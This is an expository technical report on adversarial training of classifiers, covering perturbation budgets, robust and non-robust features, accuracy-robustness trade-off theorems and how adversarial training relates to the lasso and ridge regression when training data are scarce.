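# Adversarial training with scarce data and overreliance on non-robust features

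## Adversarial training, robust and non-robust features, and scarce data

Adversarial training is a way of training a machine-learning classifier so that small, deliberately harmful changes to an input do not change its answer. The developer fits the classifier to the worst version of each training example that an attacker could produce within a set limit, rather than to the unaltered examples used in standard training. The method began as a defence for image classifiers, but researchers also study it as regularisation, a constraint that keeps a model from fitting chance patterns in its training sample.

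Researchers disagree about how well adversarial training works when examples are scarce. A classifier trained in the standard way usually puts some weight on many faint patterns, and in a small sample it is hard to tell the real patterns from the accidental ones. Some researchers find that adversarial training stops the classifier from relying on the accidental patterns. Others find that it keeps weight on the wrong patterns, or that it can increase error even under the attack it is meant to defend against.

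### Attacks and the training objective

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, in the most damaging direction, so that a model gives a wrong answer. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) demonstrated this with logistic regression, a linear classifier, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the most damaging direction raised the classifier's error rate from 1.6% to 99%, although people can still read such images easily.

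The perturbation budget, ε, limits how much an attacker can change an input, as measured by a chosen norm. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the attacker may change every feature (for an image, every pixel value) by up to ε. Under an ℓ2 budget, the Euclidean length of the whole change must stay within ε, so a large change to one feature leaves less room to change the others. Under an ℓ1 budget, the absolute changes must add up to no more than ε. The same value of ε therefore allows different attacks under different norms. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) used an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 and an ℓ2 budget of 0.314 on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 4/255 gives a change of ℓ2 length 0.87, which is well over that ℓ2 budget.

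The standard error is the probability that the classifier mislabels a new, unperturbed input. The robust error, as used in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2020), is the probability that at least one allowed perturbation δ makes f(x + δ) differ from the true label y. The robust error can never be lower than the standard error, because δ = 0 is always allowed.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the training problem as two nested optimisations:

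min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and L for the loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack and the outer minimisation is the training. E is an average over the whole population of inputs. Developers don't have the whole population, so they average over the n training examples instead. Scarce data matter because the parameters that minimise the worst-case loss on those examples may not minimise it over the population.

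No one can quickly compute an exact solution to the inner problem for a neural network. Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent, which takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the budget if it falls outside, and repeats. The developer then updates the parameters on the perturbed inputs. To check whether the attack was missing much higher losses, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is good evidence, though not proof, that a gradient-based attacker would not do much better. Their best networks kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10.

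### What an attack costs a linear classifier

The inner problem has an exact solution for a linear classifier, and most of the theory on this subject starts from it. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of wᵀx, where w holds one weight per feature. The margin, y·wᵀx, is positive when the prediction is right. A perturbation δ adds y·wᵀδ to the margin, and the attacker chooses δ to make this term as negative as possible.

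Under an ℓ∞ budget each feature has its own allowance. Feature i can take at most ε|wᵢ| off the margin, and the attacker achieves this by moving it by ε against the sign of y·wᵢ. Spending on one feature does not reduce what is available for the next, so the losses add up:

min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y·wᵀ(x + δ) = y·wᵀx − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. For other budgets the ℓ1 norm gives way to the dual norm, ‖w‖\*, defined as the largest value of wᵀδ over all δ of size at most 1. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, the dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞ (the largest single weight), and ℓ2 is its own dual. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, prove the general statement for convex losses. If the loss ℓ falls as the margin rises, the worst loss within the budget is ℓ(y·wᵀx − ε‖w‖\*), and the inner maximisation disappears from the problem.

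Take w = (2, −1, 0.5) and an input x = (1, 0.5, 1) with label +1. The clean margin is 2 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. With ε = 0.2, the three budgets give:

| Norm of the budget | Worst perturbation | Dual norm of w | Margin after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (−0.2, +0.2, −0.2) | 3.5 | 2 − 0.70 = 1.30 |
| ℓ2 | (−0.175, +0.087, −0.044) | 2.29 | 2 − 0.46 = 1.54 |
| ℓ1 | (−0.2, 0, 0) | 2 | 2 − 0.40 = 1.60 |

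The ℓ1 attacker puts its entire perturbation on the feature with the largest weight, while the ℓ∞ attacker perturbs all three features by the same amount, so even lightly weighted features let it reduce the margin. Suppose the third feature had the value 0.1 instead of 1. It would then add 0.05 to the clean margin, but the ℓ∞ attack on it would subtract 0.1. Setting its weight to zero would therefore lower the clean margin by 0.05 and raise the attacked margin by the same amount.

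Goodfellow and colleagues point out that an ℓ∞ attack shifts the score more as the number of inputs grows, even though no single input moves by more than ε. If n weights have average size m, the shift is ε·m·n. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, an average weight of 0.1 and a budget of ε = 0.25 give a shift of 19.6.

The term ε‖w‖₁ resembles the penalty in the lasso, a regression method that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the training loss and so drives many weights to exactly zero. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso produced almost indistinguishable coefficients as they varied the strength of each. But adversarial training puts the norm inside the loss, which matters for classification. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that once the classifier has large margins, the loss flattens out and the norm has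 less effect on the weights, whereas an ordinary ℓ1 penalty continues to shrink them. In their MNIST experiments, adversarial training worked well at ε = 0.25, while an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer with a coefficient of only 0.0025 was so strong that the network's training error stayed above 5%. They also warn that adversarial training worsens underfitting when a model fits poorly to begin with, because its margins never become large.

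### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definitions. A feature is any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It could be the value of a single pixel or a measure of how furry an animal looks. A feature is useful if it correlates positively with the label, so that E[y·f(x)] > 0. It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive after an attacker changes each input to lower it as much as the budget allows, so that E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0. A useful feature that is not robustly useful is a non-robust feature. It helps on clean data, but an attacker can remove or reverse its correlation with the label within the budget.

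Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, the attacker lowers y·xᵢ by exactly ε for a single input coordinate xᵢ, so the feature is robust when its average correlation with the label, |E[y·xᵢ]|, exceeds ε. Tsipras and colleagues reach the same threshold, as a rough rule, from the margin identity. A pixel that is robust at one budget can therefore be non-robust at a larger one.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether photographs contain useful non-robust features, since adversarial examples might have exploited only noise that networks had picked up from a finite sample. They built a training set in which, as far as possible, only non-robust features predicted the label. To build it, they first trained a standard classifier on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class, used projected gradient descent with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 to perturb the image until the classifier assigned it to that class,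 and relabelled it accordingly. A dog with an imperceptible change might now be labelled "cat", so the whole dataset looks mislabelled to a person. They then trained a new network on this dataset in the standard way and tested it on the original test images with their true labels.

With targets chosen at random, the new network reached 63.3% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% and training on the original data gives 95.3%. On a version of the ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. With random targets, however, the perturbation may carry a little robust information about the target class, and Gabriel Goh showed that a classifier can get a little accuracy from this leak. A second version addresses this by giving every image of one class the label of the next class in a fixed order, so that the robust features, what a person sees in the picture,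 consistently indicated the wrong class on the test set. The network still reached 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the ImageNet subset. Since the test images were new, patterns that existed only by chance in the training images cannot explain these scores. At least some non-robust features are therefore real regularities, and a classifier that doesn't use them loses real information.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues replicated both versions on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (January 2026) and got 62.0% with random targets and 33.4% with the fixed order. The second figure is ten points below the original but still far above chance, so the main finding stands.

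Crawford and colleagues also show that non-robust features do not explain every adversarial example. Using a method that Preetum Nakkiran proposed in 2019, they made perturbations that fooled one network but did not change the predictions of others trained identically from different random starting points. Networks trained on relabelled sets of these images scored 11.3% and 7.8% on the real test set, about the same as guessing. Crawford and colleagues call such perturbations "adversarial bugs", flaws in one particular set of weights that correspond to no pattern in the data. Bugs are common when the perturbation budget is tiny. At an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, 64.3% of the successful attacks on a standard network barely changed the averaged output of four sibling networks, but at 8/255 only 0.2% did so. At the budgets used in most experiments, then, attacks on standard networks mostly work through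 features. However, the sibling networks shared their training images and differed only in their random seeds, so this measure would count a chance pattern in those images as a feature. Only accuracy on fresh test images separates real patterns from chance ones.

The replication gives more reason to qualify the results of a companion experiment. Ilyas and colleagues had also built a "robust" dataset by altering images until they matched the originals only in the features that an adversarially trained network used. Standard training on that dataset produced a partly robust classifier, with 21.85% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, compared with 70.90% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues found the same pattern under ℓ∞ attacks. Their network trained on the robust dataset had 42.2% accuracy at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network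 had 61.6%. They attribute the gap to non-robust features that the network relearned from the filtered images.

### A two-part model of the data, and what counts as scarce

Photographs do not come with a list of their features, so theorists work with artificial data in which they know every feature's true strength. The usual model has one strong feature and d weak ones. In the version of Lee and colleagues, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance, and

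x₁ ~ N(y, σ_A²), and x₂, …, x_{d+1} ~ N(ηy, σ_B²) independently

where N(μ, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², η is a small number below 1, and σ_A is much smaller than σ_B. The older version by Tsipras and colleagues has the same weak features with variance 1, but its strong feature equals y with some probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. By the threshold rule, an ℓ∞ budget between η and 1 makes the first feature robust and all the others non-robust. Several theorems about adversarial training with plentiful data rest on this model.

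Weak features matter because there are many of them. Let d = 10,000, η = 0.03 and σ_B = 1. Any one weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time, but the average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so it has the right sign 99.9% of the time.

That calculation assumes we know whether each feature is positively or negatively correlated with the label. A developer has to estimate this from n examples, and the natural estimate for feature j is the sample correlation, (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢⱼ. Each term yᵢxᵢⱼ has mean η and standard deviation σ, so the average of n independent terms has mean η and standard deviation σ/√n, which is the typical error in the estimate. Tsipras and colleagues compare this error to tossing a fair coin N times, where the difference between the number of heads and tails is typically of order √N. Even a feature unrelated to the label will typically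 have a sample correlation of about σ/√n, and standard training will give it some weight.

With n = 1,000, the error in this example is 0.032, slightly more than the true mean of 0.03. About 17% of the weak features then appear to have the wrong sign, and the largest sample correlation among the 10,000 is near 0.15, five times its true value. With n = 100,000, the error falls to 0.003 and nearly every feature has the right sign. The strong feature needs far less data, so a training set can be large enough for it but too small for the weak features. If σ_A is 0.1, ten examples are enough to estimate the strong feature's mean to within about 0.03.

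Even at n = 1,000, the weak features are still useful. A classifier that uses the 10,000 sample correlations as its weights is right about 98% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect knowledge. The individual estimates are poor, but their errors partly cancel in the sum. Much of the later disagreement depends on this, because a method that removes weak features one by one discards their combined signal along with their noise.

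Whether data is scarce also depends on the number of features. With more features, the strongest chance correlation in a sample is larger. Ribeiro and colleagues give its order of magnitude as σ√(log p / n) for n examples, p features of bounded size and label noise of standard deviation σ, so it grows slowly with p. A sharper change comes when the parameters outnumber the examples, because many weight vectors can then fit the training data exactly. For regression, they prove that adversarial training with any budget below a computable threshold selects the exact fit with the smallest dual norm. The resulting model therefore still reproduces every training label, including the noise.

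Lee and colleagues divide non-robust features by how well the sample represents them. They call a feature "sufficient" if its values in the training set resemble its true distribution, and "insufficient" if they don't because there is too little data. This report uses the plainer terms "well-sampled" and "poorly sampled". A poorly sampled non-robust feature is a weak feature that looks robust in the training set. Because σ/√n shrinks as examples are added, a feature that is poorly sampled in a small training set can be well sampled in a larger one.

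## What happens to weak features when data are plentiful

With unlimited data, the developer knows every feature's true correlation with the label, so no weak feature looks stronger than it is. If adversarial training then reduces the weight on a weak feature, the classifier loses a real signal rather than a chance pattern.

Tsipras and colleagues found that raising the training budget in adversarial training steadily lowered the standard accuracy of image classifiers. This is surprising because adversarial training resembles data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training examples with their labels unchanged, which usually improves accuracy on ordinary inputs. They used the two-part model of the data to show that such a decline can occur even when data are unlimited.

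### Pooling weak features, and reversing them

In their version of the model, the strong feature x₁ matches the label y with probability p, and the d weak features have variance 1. Suppose a classifier ignores x₁ and averages the weak features. The average follows N(ηy, 1/d), so its sign matches y with probability Φ(η√d), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. When η = 3/√d, this probability is Φ(3), or 99.87%, and a larger η raises it. The earlier example, with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, has exactly this value of η.

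An ℓ∞ attacker can lower y·xⱼ by ε for every weak feature at once, which lowers their average by ε too. Averaging shrinks the noise but not the attack, because the attacker pushes every feature the same way. The accuracy under attack is Φ((η − ε)√d):

| Budget ε | Signal left in the average | Accuracy of the average | Accuracy of x₁ alone (p = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 99.87% | 95% |
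| 0.01 | 0.02 | 97.7% | 95% |
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 84.1% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 0 | 50% | 95% |
| 0.04 | −0.01 | 15.9% | 95% |
| 0.06 | −0.03 | 0.13% | 95% |

At ε = η, the attacker erases the signal in the weak features. At ε = 2η, these features follow N(−ηy, 1), the distribution they would normally have under the opposite label, so the classifier's error rate equals its accuracy before the attack. Yet this shift of 0.06 is tiny compared with the features' standard deviation of 1.

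This depends on the norm. An ℓ2 attacker with ε = 0.06 who spread the change evenly over all 10,000 features could move each feature, and therefore their average, by only 0.0006.

### Why high accuracy limits robustness in this model

Tsipras and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2.1 that no classifier can combine x₁ with the weak features and keep most of the benefit of both. If a classifier's standard error is at most δ, its robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attacker with ε ≥ 2η is at most δ·p/(1 − p). With p = 0.95 the bound is 19δ, so a classifier with 1% standard error has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 0.1% standard error has at most 1.9%.

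The proof uses two kinds of input that no classifier can tell apart. Suppose the attacker leaves x₁ alone and moves every weak feature by 2η towards the opposite label. A positive example whose strong feature is right then has x₁ = +1 and weak features distributed like those of a negative example. A clean negative example whose strong feature is wrong has the same distribution, so any classifier must answer +1 with the same probability, q, on both.

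Those answers are correct for the attacked positives, which make up a share p of all positives, and wrong for the clean negatives, which make up a share 1 − p of all negatives. They add pq to the accuracy under attack and (1 − p)q to the clean error, and the ratio of these is 0.95 to 0.05, or 19. The inputs with x₁ = −1 give a ratio of 1 to 19, and the same reasoning applies with the classes swapped. So the accuracy under attack cannot exceed 19 times the clean error.

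The theorem covers every classifier, including neural networks, and more data cannot loosen the bound. At δ = 5% the bound is 95%, and a classifier that uses x₁ alone reaches it. The severity of the trade-off depends on how often the strong feature is wrong. With p = 0.99 the bound rises to 99δ, and if x₁ were always right, a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Tsipras and colleagues contrast their model with one by Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues. In Schmidt's model, robust learning needs many more examples than standard learning, but with unlimited data a simple linear classifier is both accurate and robust. So the trade-off comes from the particular distribution of features that Tsipras and colleagues chose and isn't a general law.

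### What each kind of training selects

Theorem 2.2 turns from what is possible to what training produces. It concerns the soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier that minimises

E[max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx)] + (λ/2)‖w‖₂²

The first term is the hinge loss, which is zero once the margin reaches 1, and the second penalises large weights. Tsipras and colleagues prove that, for η ≥ 4/√d and weights of total length 1, minimising this objective over the whole population gives a classifier with more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy at ε ≥ 2η. Minimising the loss under attack gives a classifier that relies only on x₁, and its standard and robust accuracy are both p.

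To prove the standard half of the theorem, we can treat the weak features as a single feature, z = (1/√d) Σ xⱼ, because they are interchangeable and the best solution weights them equally. When η = 4/√d, z follows N(4y, 1). If x₁ had more weight than z, the examples on which x₁ is wrong would have an average hinge loss above 0.016. With p = 0.95, these examples are 5% of the population, so the total loss would be above 0.0008. Putting all the weight on z gives a total loss below 0.0004. Standard training therefore gives z at least as much weight as x₁, and z determines nearly every prediction. After an attack with ε = 2η, z follows N(−4y, 1), so nearly every prediction is wrong.

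The adversarial half of the argument relies on the lemma that the best weight on every weak feature is exactly zero once ε is at least η. Tsipras and colleagues state it for ε ≥ 2η, but their short proof has a sign error. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) gives a cleaner and more general proof. It assumes only that the features are independent of one another given the label and have opposite means in the two classes, so they need not be normally distributed.

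The margin identity turns the hinge loss under attack into max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx + ε‖w‖₁). Write this as max(0, 1 + Σ cⱼ), where cⱼ = ε|wⱼ| − wⱼ·y·xⱼ is what feature j adds to the loss argument. For a weak feature i,

E[cᵢ] = ε|wᵢ| − wᵢη ≥ (ε − η)|wᵢ| ≥ 0

On average, then, any weight on the feature pushes the argument up or leaves it where it was. Now let A stand for 1 plus the contributions of all the other features. The function max(0, ·) is convex, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Averaging over xᵢ while holding the label and the other features fixed gives

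E[max(0, A + cᵢ)] ≥ E[max(0, A + E[cᵢ])] ≥ E[max(0, A)]

The last expression is the loss with wᵢ = 0. Setting wᵢ to 0 cannot raise the loss, and it strictly lowers the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂², so a solution with wᵢ ≠ 0 cannot be optimal. The proof requires only that the loss be convex and increasing in its argument, so it also works for logistic regression with the same penalty.

The converse also holds for independent features. If we start from wᵢ = 0 and add a little weight of the right sign, the expected hinge loss changes at the rate (ε − |E[y·xᵢ]|) times the probability that A is positive. This rate is negative when the correlation exceeds ε, so training gives the feature some weight. The threshold rule is therefore exact in this setting, and adversarial training keeps a feature if its correlation with the label exceeds ε and drops it otherwise. The number of weak features makes no difference,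 even though 10,000 of them together classify clean data almost perfectly. In the running example, training with ε = 0.06 lowers standard accuracy from about 99.9% to 95% and raises robust accuracy from near zero to 95%.

The rule can fail when features are not independent. Suppose x₁ = y + n and x₂ = n, where n is noise with standard deviation 2. The second feature has no correlation with the label, so the rule would discard it at any budget, but x₁ − x₂ equals y exactly. At ε = 0.1, weights of (1, −1) leave every example a margin of 0.8 after the attack, while weights of (1, 0) leave about a third of examples on the wrong side. A feature uncorrelated with the label can therefore still be useful because it cancels noise in another. Neighbouring pixels in photographs share a good deal of variation, so the rule can only be approximate for them.

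The strong feature is subject to the same threshold. Balcan and colleagues note that the average of y·x₁ is 2p − 1, which is 0.9 when p = 0.95. An attacker needs a budget of 1 to change the sign of x₁, so a classifier using x₁ alone would have 95% robust accuracy at ε = 0.95. Training at that budget would still set the weight on x₁ to zero, because the hinge loss depends on how wrong the classifier is on the 5% of examples where x₁ has the wrong sign, as well as on how many there are. Theorem 2.2's guarantee of robust accuracy p for any ε below 1 therefore holds for the test-time budget, but the training budget has to stay below 2p − 1.

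### Fives and sevens

Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same threshold in real data by training linear classifiers to tell the digit 5 from the digit 7 in MNIST. They used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, with pixel values between 0 and 1. When the two classes are equally common, a pixel's correlation with the label is half the difference between its average brightness in 7s and in 5s. Under the rule, a pixel should therefore keep weight only if its two averages differ by at least 0.4, since the attacker can move each average 0.2 toward the other.

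The standard classifier put weight on pixels all over the image, including background pixels with almost no correlation with the label. The adversarially trained classifier used a small number of strongly correlated pixels and gave essentially no weight to pixels whose correlation fell below a cut-off set by the attack budget. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on the training images from 98.38% to 94.05% but raised robust accuracy on test images from 14.95% to 74.65%. The results fit the theory well, even though pixels violate its independence assumption.

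The standard accuracies on test images are less trustworthy. The final version of the table lists 92.10% for the standard classifier and 70.05% for the adversarially trained one. The second figure cannot be right, because it is lower than that classifier's robust accuracy. An earlier version has the two figures reversed.

If adversarial training of a linear model mostly selects features, a developer could select them directly. Tsipras and colleagues ranked pixels by their correlation with the label and ran standard training on only the highest-ranked ones. As they included more weakly correlated pixels, standard accuracy rose and robustness fell. With only a few strongly correlated pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one, even though it was trained without perturbed images. This suggests that, at least for this task, most of the benefit of adversarial training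 comes from excluding weakly correlated pixels. But the developer has to estimate the correlations from the training sample, and errors in those estimates make the ranking less reliable. Adversarial training also does not always reduce standard accuracy. The same team found that it improved standard accuracy on MNIST when the training set was small.

### Whether training reaches the zero-weight solution

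The lemma describes the minimum of the worst-case loss, but training may not reach that minimum. Balcan and colleagues study adversarial training as a game between an attacker, who chooses perturbations to raise the loss, and a trainer, who chooses weights to lower it. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own choice. For a linear classifier with independent features, Balcan and colleagues prove that a Nash equilibrium exists and that every equilibrium has the same weights, which are zero on every non-robust feature.

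At equilibrium, the attacker uses only half its budget of 2η. It shifts each weak feature by exactly the feature's mean, η, so that the feature carries no information about the label. The trainer then has no reason to give the feature any weight, and while the weight is zero, shifting the feature further would not increase the loss. If the attacker used the full budget, the feature would point to the wrong label, and the trainer could reduce the loss by giving it a weight of the opposite sign.

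This problem can arise when the attacker and trainer take turns, with the attacker finding the worst perturbation for the current weights and the trainer then finding the best weights for those perturbed examples. Suppose η = 0.03, ε = 0.06, and a weak feature starts with a positive weight. The attacker lowers the feature's mean for positive examples to −0.03. The feature now points to the wrong class, and the trainer, who treats the perturbed examples as fixed, makes its weight negative or zero. If the weight is negative, the attacker raises the mean to 0.09, and the trainer makes the next weight positive or zero.

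Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights never settle, at zero or anywhere else, when there are enough weak features and the penalty λ is large enough. The condition on λ is demanding. Even with arbitrarily many weak features of variance 1, the simplified form of their theorem requires λ above 1/(2(1 − p)²), which is about 5.6 for p = 0.7 and 200 for p = 0.95.

Their simulation shows the failure at a much smaller penalty, λ = 0.01, which their theorem does not cover. Of its 2,000 features, one was strong and right 70% of the time, and the rest were weak, with mean 0.01 and standard deviation 0.01. The attacker's budget was 0.02. Alternating training on 10,000 examples gave 100% standard accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, as one would expect from standard training. Directly minimising the formula that contains ε‖w‖₁ gave 70% for both, as the lemma predicts. However, these weak features are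 unusually reliable, since each is right 84% of the time by itself, compared with 51.2% in the running example.

On MNIST, with 8,000 images of the digits 0 and 1 and an attack budget of 64/255, direct minimisation reached about 80% robust accuracy after ten rounds, while the alternating method reached about 20%. The trainer took five gradient steps, each a small change to the weights, between attacks. When it took only one, the two methods had similar robust accuracy. Compared with one step, two steps lowered the alternating method's robust accuracy by about ten percentage points, and three lowered it by almost twenty.

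The slope of ε|wᵢ| is ε or −ε, depending on the sign of the weight, and a freshly perturbed example contributes that same slope. The first step after a new attack is therefore also a step down the true worst-case loss. Further steps use perturbations the attacker chose for the old weights. Adversarial training usually computes a new attack before every update, so I don't expect this failure to be common in practice, at least for linear models.

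A neural network has no such formula to minimise, so developers have to alternate between perturbing the training inputs and updating the network. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, when the data have a suitable structure, standard training can reach a solution dominated by non-robust features, while adversarial training reaches one that uses the robust features. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 held roughly constant while they kept the learning rate, the size of each update, fixed. After they lowered it, the network began to fit non-robust features in its perturbed training images, and what it learned from them did not carry over to new images.

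## The view that adversarial training helps by discarding chance correlations

When data are plentiful, adversarial training lowers standard accuracy by removing weak features that carry real information. In a small sample, many weak correlations arise by chance, so a classifier that ignores them should do better on new inputs. Tsipras and colleagues found signs of both effects when they varied the size of the training set.

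### Standard accuracy as the training set grows

They trained neural networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, their name for ImageNet photographs grouped into a few broad classes. For each subset size they compared standard with adversarial training and measured accuracy on unperturbed test images. They ran the comparison once with ℓ2 attacks and once with ℓ∞ attacks. Their default budgets, for pixel values between 0 and 1, and the overall pattern were:

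| Dataset | ℓ2 budget | ℓ∞ budget | Few training images | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 0.3 | Clear gain in standard accuracy | Loss |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4/255 | Weaker effect | Loss |
| Restricted ImageNet | 1 | 0.005 | Weaker effect | Loss |

On the full training sets, adversarial training with the ℓ∞ budgets lowered standard accuracy from 99.31% to 97.37% on MNIST and from 92.20% to 86.54% on CIFAR-10. The ℓ2 budgets lowered it less, to 99.24% and 88.38%. Part of the loss might have come from never training on unaltered images, so Tsipras and colleagues also tried leaving half of each batch unperturbed. On CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, this raised standard accuracy only to 88.27%, and robust accuracy fell by about two points. Some results show adversarial training comparing worse with standard training as data increases, but in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt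 Generalization* (2019), the loss of standard accuracy shrinks as the training set grows.

Tsipras and colleagues explain the gain on small samples by treating adversarial training as a form of data augmentation. If a good classifier should ignore adversarial perturbations anyway, then training on the worst of them teaches the model something useful that it may not learn from a small sample alone. They suggest that the effect is weaker on photographs because ignoring such perturbations may matter less there.

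Their coin-toss comparison suggests another explanation. A standard classifier gives weight to chance correlations, which they call "hallucinated" information, and adversarial training would remove much of it. But they make the comparison only for linear classifiers and do not test whether this explains the gain on MNIST. They also do not compare adversarial training with an ordinary weight penalty tuned for each sample size, so a simpler regulariser might have done as well.

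### How a threshold removes noise

A calculation shows how much noise adversarial training could remove. Take a feature with variance 1 that has nothing to do with the label. Its sample correlation over n examples has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√n, and is close to normally distributed. The probability that it exceeds ε in size is therefore

2(1 − Φ(ε√n))

For ε = 0.3, this probability is 13% at n = 25, 0.3% at n = 100 and about two in a billion at n = 400. With 10,000 such features, about 1,340 would pass the threshold at n = 25, about 27 at n = 100 and almost certainly none at n = 400.

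To see what this does to accuracy, we need the weights that training would choose. Consider the hinge loss with a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂² large enough that no training example reaches a margin of 1. The loss under an ℓ∞ attack is then 1 − y·wᵀx + ε‖w‖₁ for every example. Averaged over the training set, feature j contributes

−wⱼcⱼ + ε|wⱼ| + (λ/2)wⱼ²

where cⱼ is its sample correlation. Each weight appears in its own term, so training can choose each one separately, and the best choice is

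wⱼ = sign(cⱼ) · max(|cⱼ| − ε, 0) / λ

Standard training is the case ε = 0, where every weight is proportional to the sample correlation. Adversarial training sets the weight to zero if the correlation is below ε and otherwise subtracts ε from its size. This is the same threshold rule, applied to the sample correlations instead of the true ones.

Suppose the data have one strong feature, distributed as N(y, 0.5²), 100 real but weak features distributed as N(0.2y, 1), and 900 noise features distributed as N(0, 1). With a training budget of 0.3, the results are approximately:

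| Training examples | Noise features kept | Real weak features kept | Standard accuracy after standard training | Standard accuracy after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 13% | 31% | 77% | 82% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 16% | 91% | 97% |
| 400 | None | 2.3% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| 1,600 | None | 0.003% | 98.8% | 97.7% |
| Unlimited | None | None | 99.2% | 97.7% |

With 100 examples, standard training gives a score with an average margin of 5, leaving out the common factor 1/λ. The strong feature contributes 1 and the real weak features contribute 4. The score's variance is 14.25, of which 10 comes from chance errors in the 1,000 weights on weak and noise features. Adversarial training cuts the weight on the strong feature from 1 to 0.7 but removes nearly all of the chance errors, so the smaller signal is much easier to distinguish from the remaining noise.

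More data reduces the chance errors even without adversarial training. By 1,600 examples, these errors add only 0.6 to the variance, and the 100 real weak features have become worth using. Adversarial training still discards those features because their true correlation of 0.2 is below the budget. The two methods are equally accurate at about 500 examples, and beyond that, discarding the weak features lowers accuracy. This reproduces the reversal that Tsipras and colleagues observed, although a linear model with invented features cannot establish that the same thing happened in their networks.

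The ℓ2 results are harder to explain this way. In the same simplified classifier, an ℓ2 budget shrinks all the weights by the same proportion, unless it is large enough to set them all to zero. This doesn't change the sign of the score, so every prediction stays the same. Yet Tsipras and colleagues found a clear gain on MNIST with ℓ2 attacks too, so discarding individual features cannot be the only way adversarial training helps.

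### The lasso, ridge regression and exact fits

Statisticians have long controlled chance correlations by penalising the weights, as the lasso does. Ridge regression, another such method, penalises ‖w‖₂² and shrinks weights without normally eliminating them. Ribeiro and colleagues worked out how adversarial training relates to both in linear regression, where the label is a number and the loss is the squared error. The attacker can always push the prediction further from the label, which makes the average worst-case loss

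(1/n) Σ (|yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ| + ε‖w‖\*)²

Xie and Huo (2024), in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression*, expand the square for an ℓ∞ budget:

mean squared error + 2ε‖w‖₁ × mean absolute error + ε²‖w‖₁²

When ε is small, the last term is negligible. The remaining terms look like the lasso with λ equal to 2ε times the mean absolute error, except that this λ changes with the weights.

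Ribeiro and colleagues prove that ℓ∞ adversarial training and the lasso have exactly matching solutions if the labels are positive, every feature averages zero over the training set, and the weights are small enough that no prediction can exceed its label. All the errors yᵢ − wᵀxᵢ are then positive or zero, so the mean absolute error equals the mean label for all such weights. The extra loss therefore depends only on ‖w‖₁, and each such ℓ∞ solution is also the lasso solution for some λ, though no simple formula converts one setting into the other. For features distributed symmetrically around zero, a similar equivalence holds approximately without the other conditions. This accounts for the nearly identical coefficients in their diabetes experiment.

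The same argument connects ℓ2 budgets with ridge regression. For normally distributed data, *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) gives the worst-case loss as the ordinary loss plus two terms. The first is proportional to ‖w‖₂², as in ridge regression, and the second to ‖w‖₂ times the square root of the ordinary loss. The second term has a sharp point at w = 0, which makes an all-zero solution possible. On the diabetes data, Ribeiro and colleagues found that ridge regression and ℓ2 adversarial training gave similar coefficients until the budget became large. Adversarial training then set them all to zero.

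They also show that, for an ℓ∞ attack with budget ε, every weight is zero if and only if |Σ yᵢxᵢⱼ| ≤ ε Σ|yᵢ| for every feature j. When the labels are +1 and −1, this means that no feature has a sample correlation above ε, the same threshold as in the classification example.

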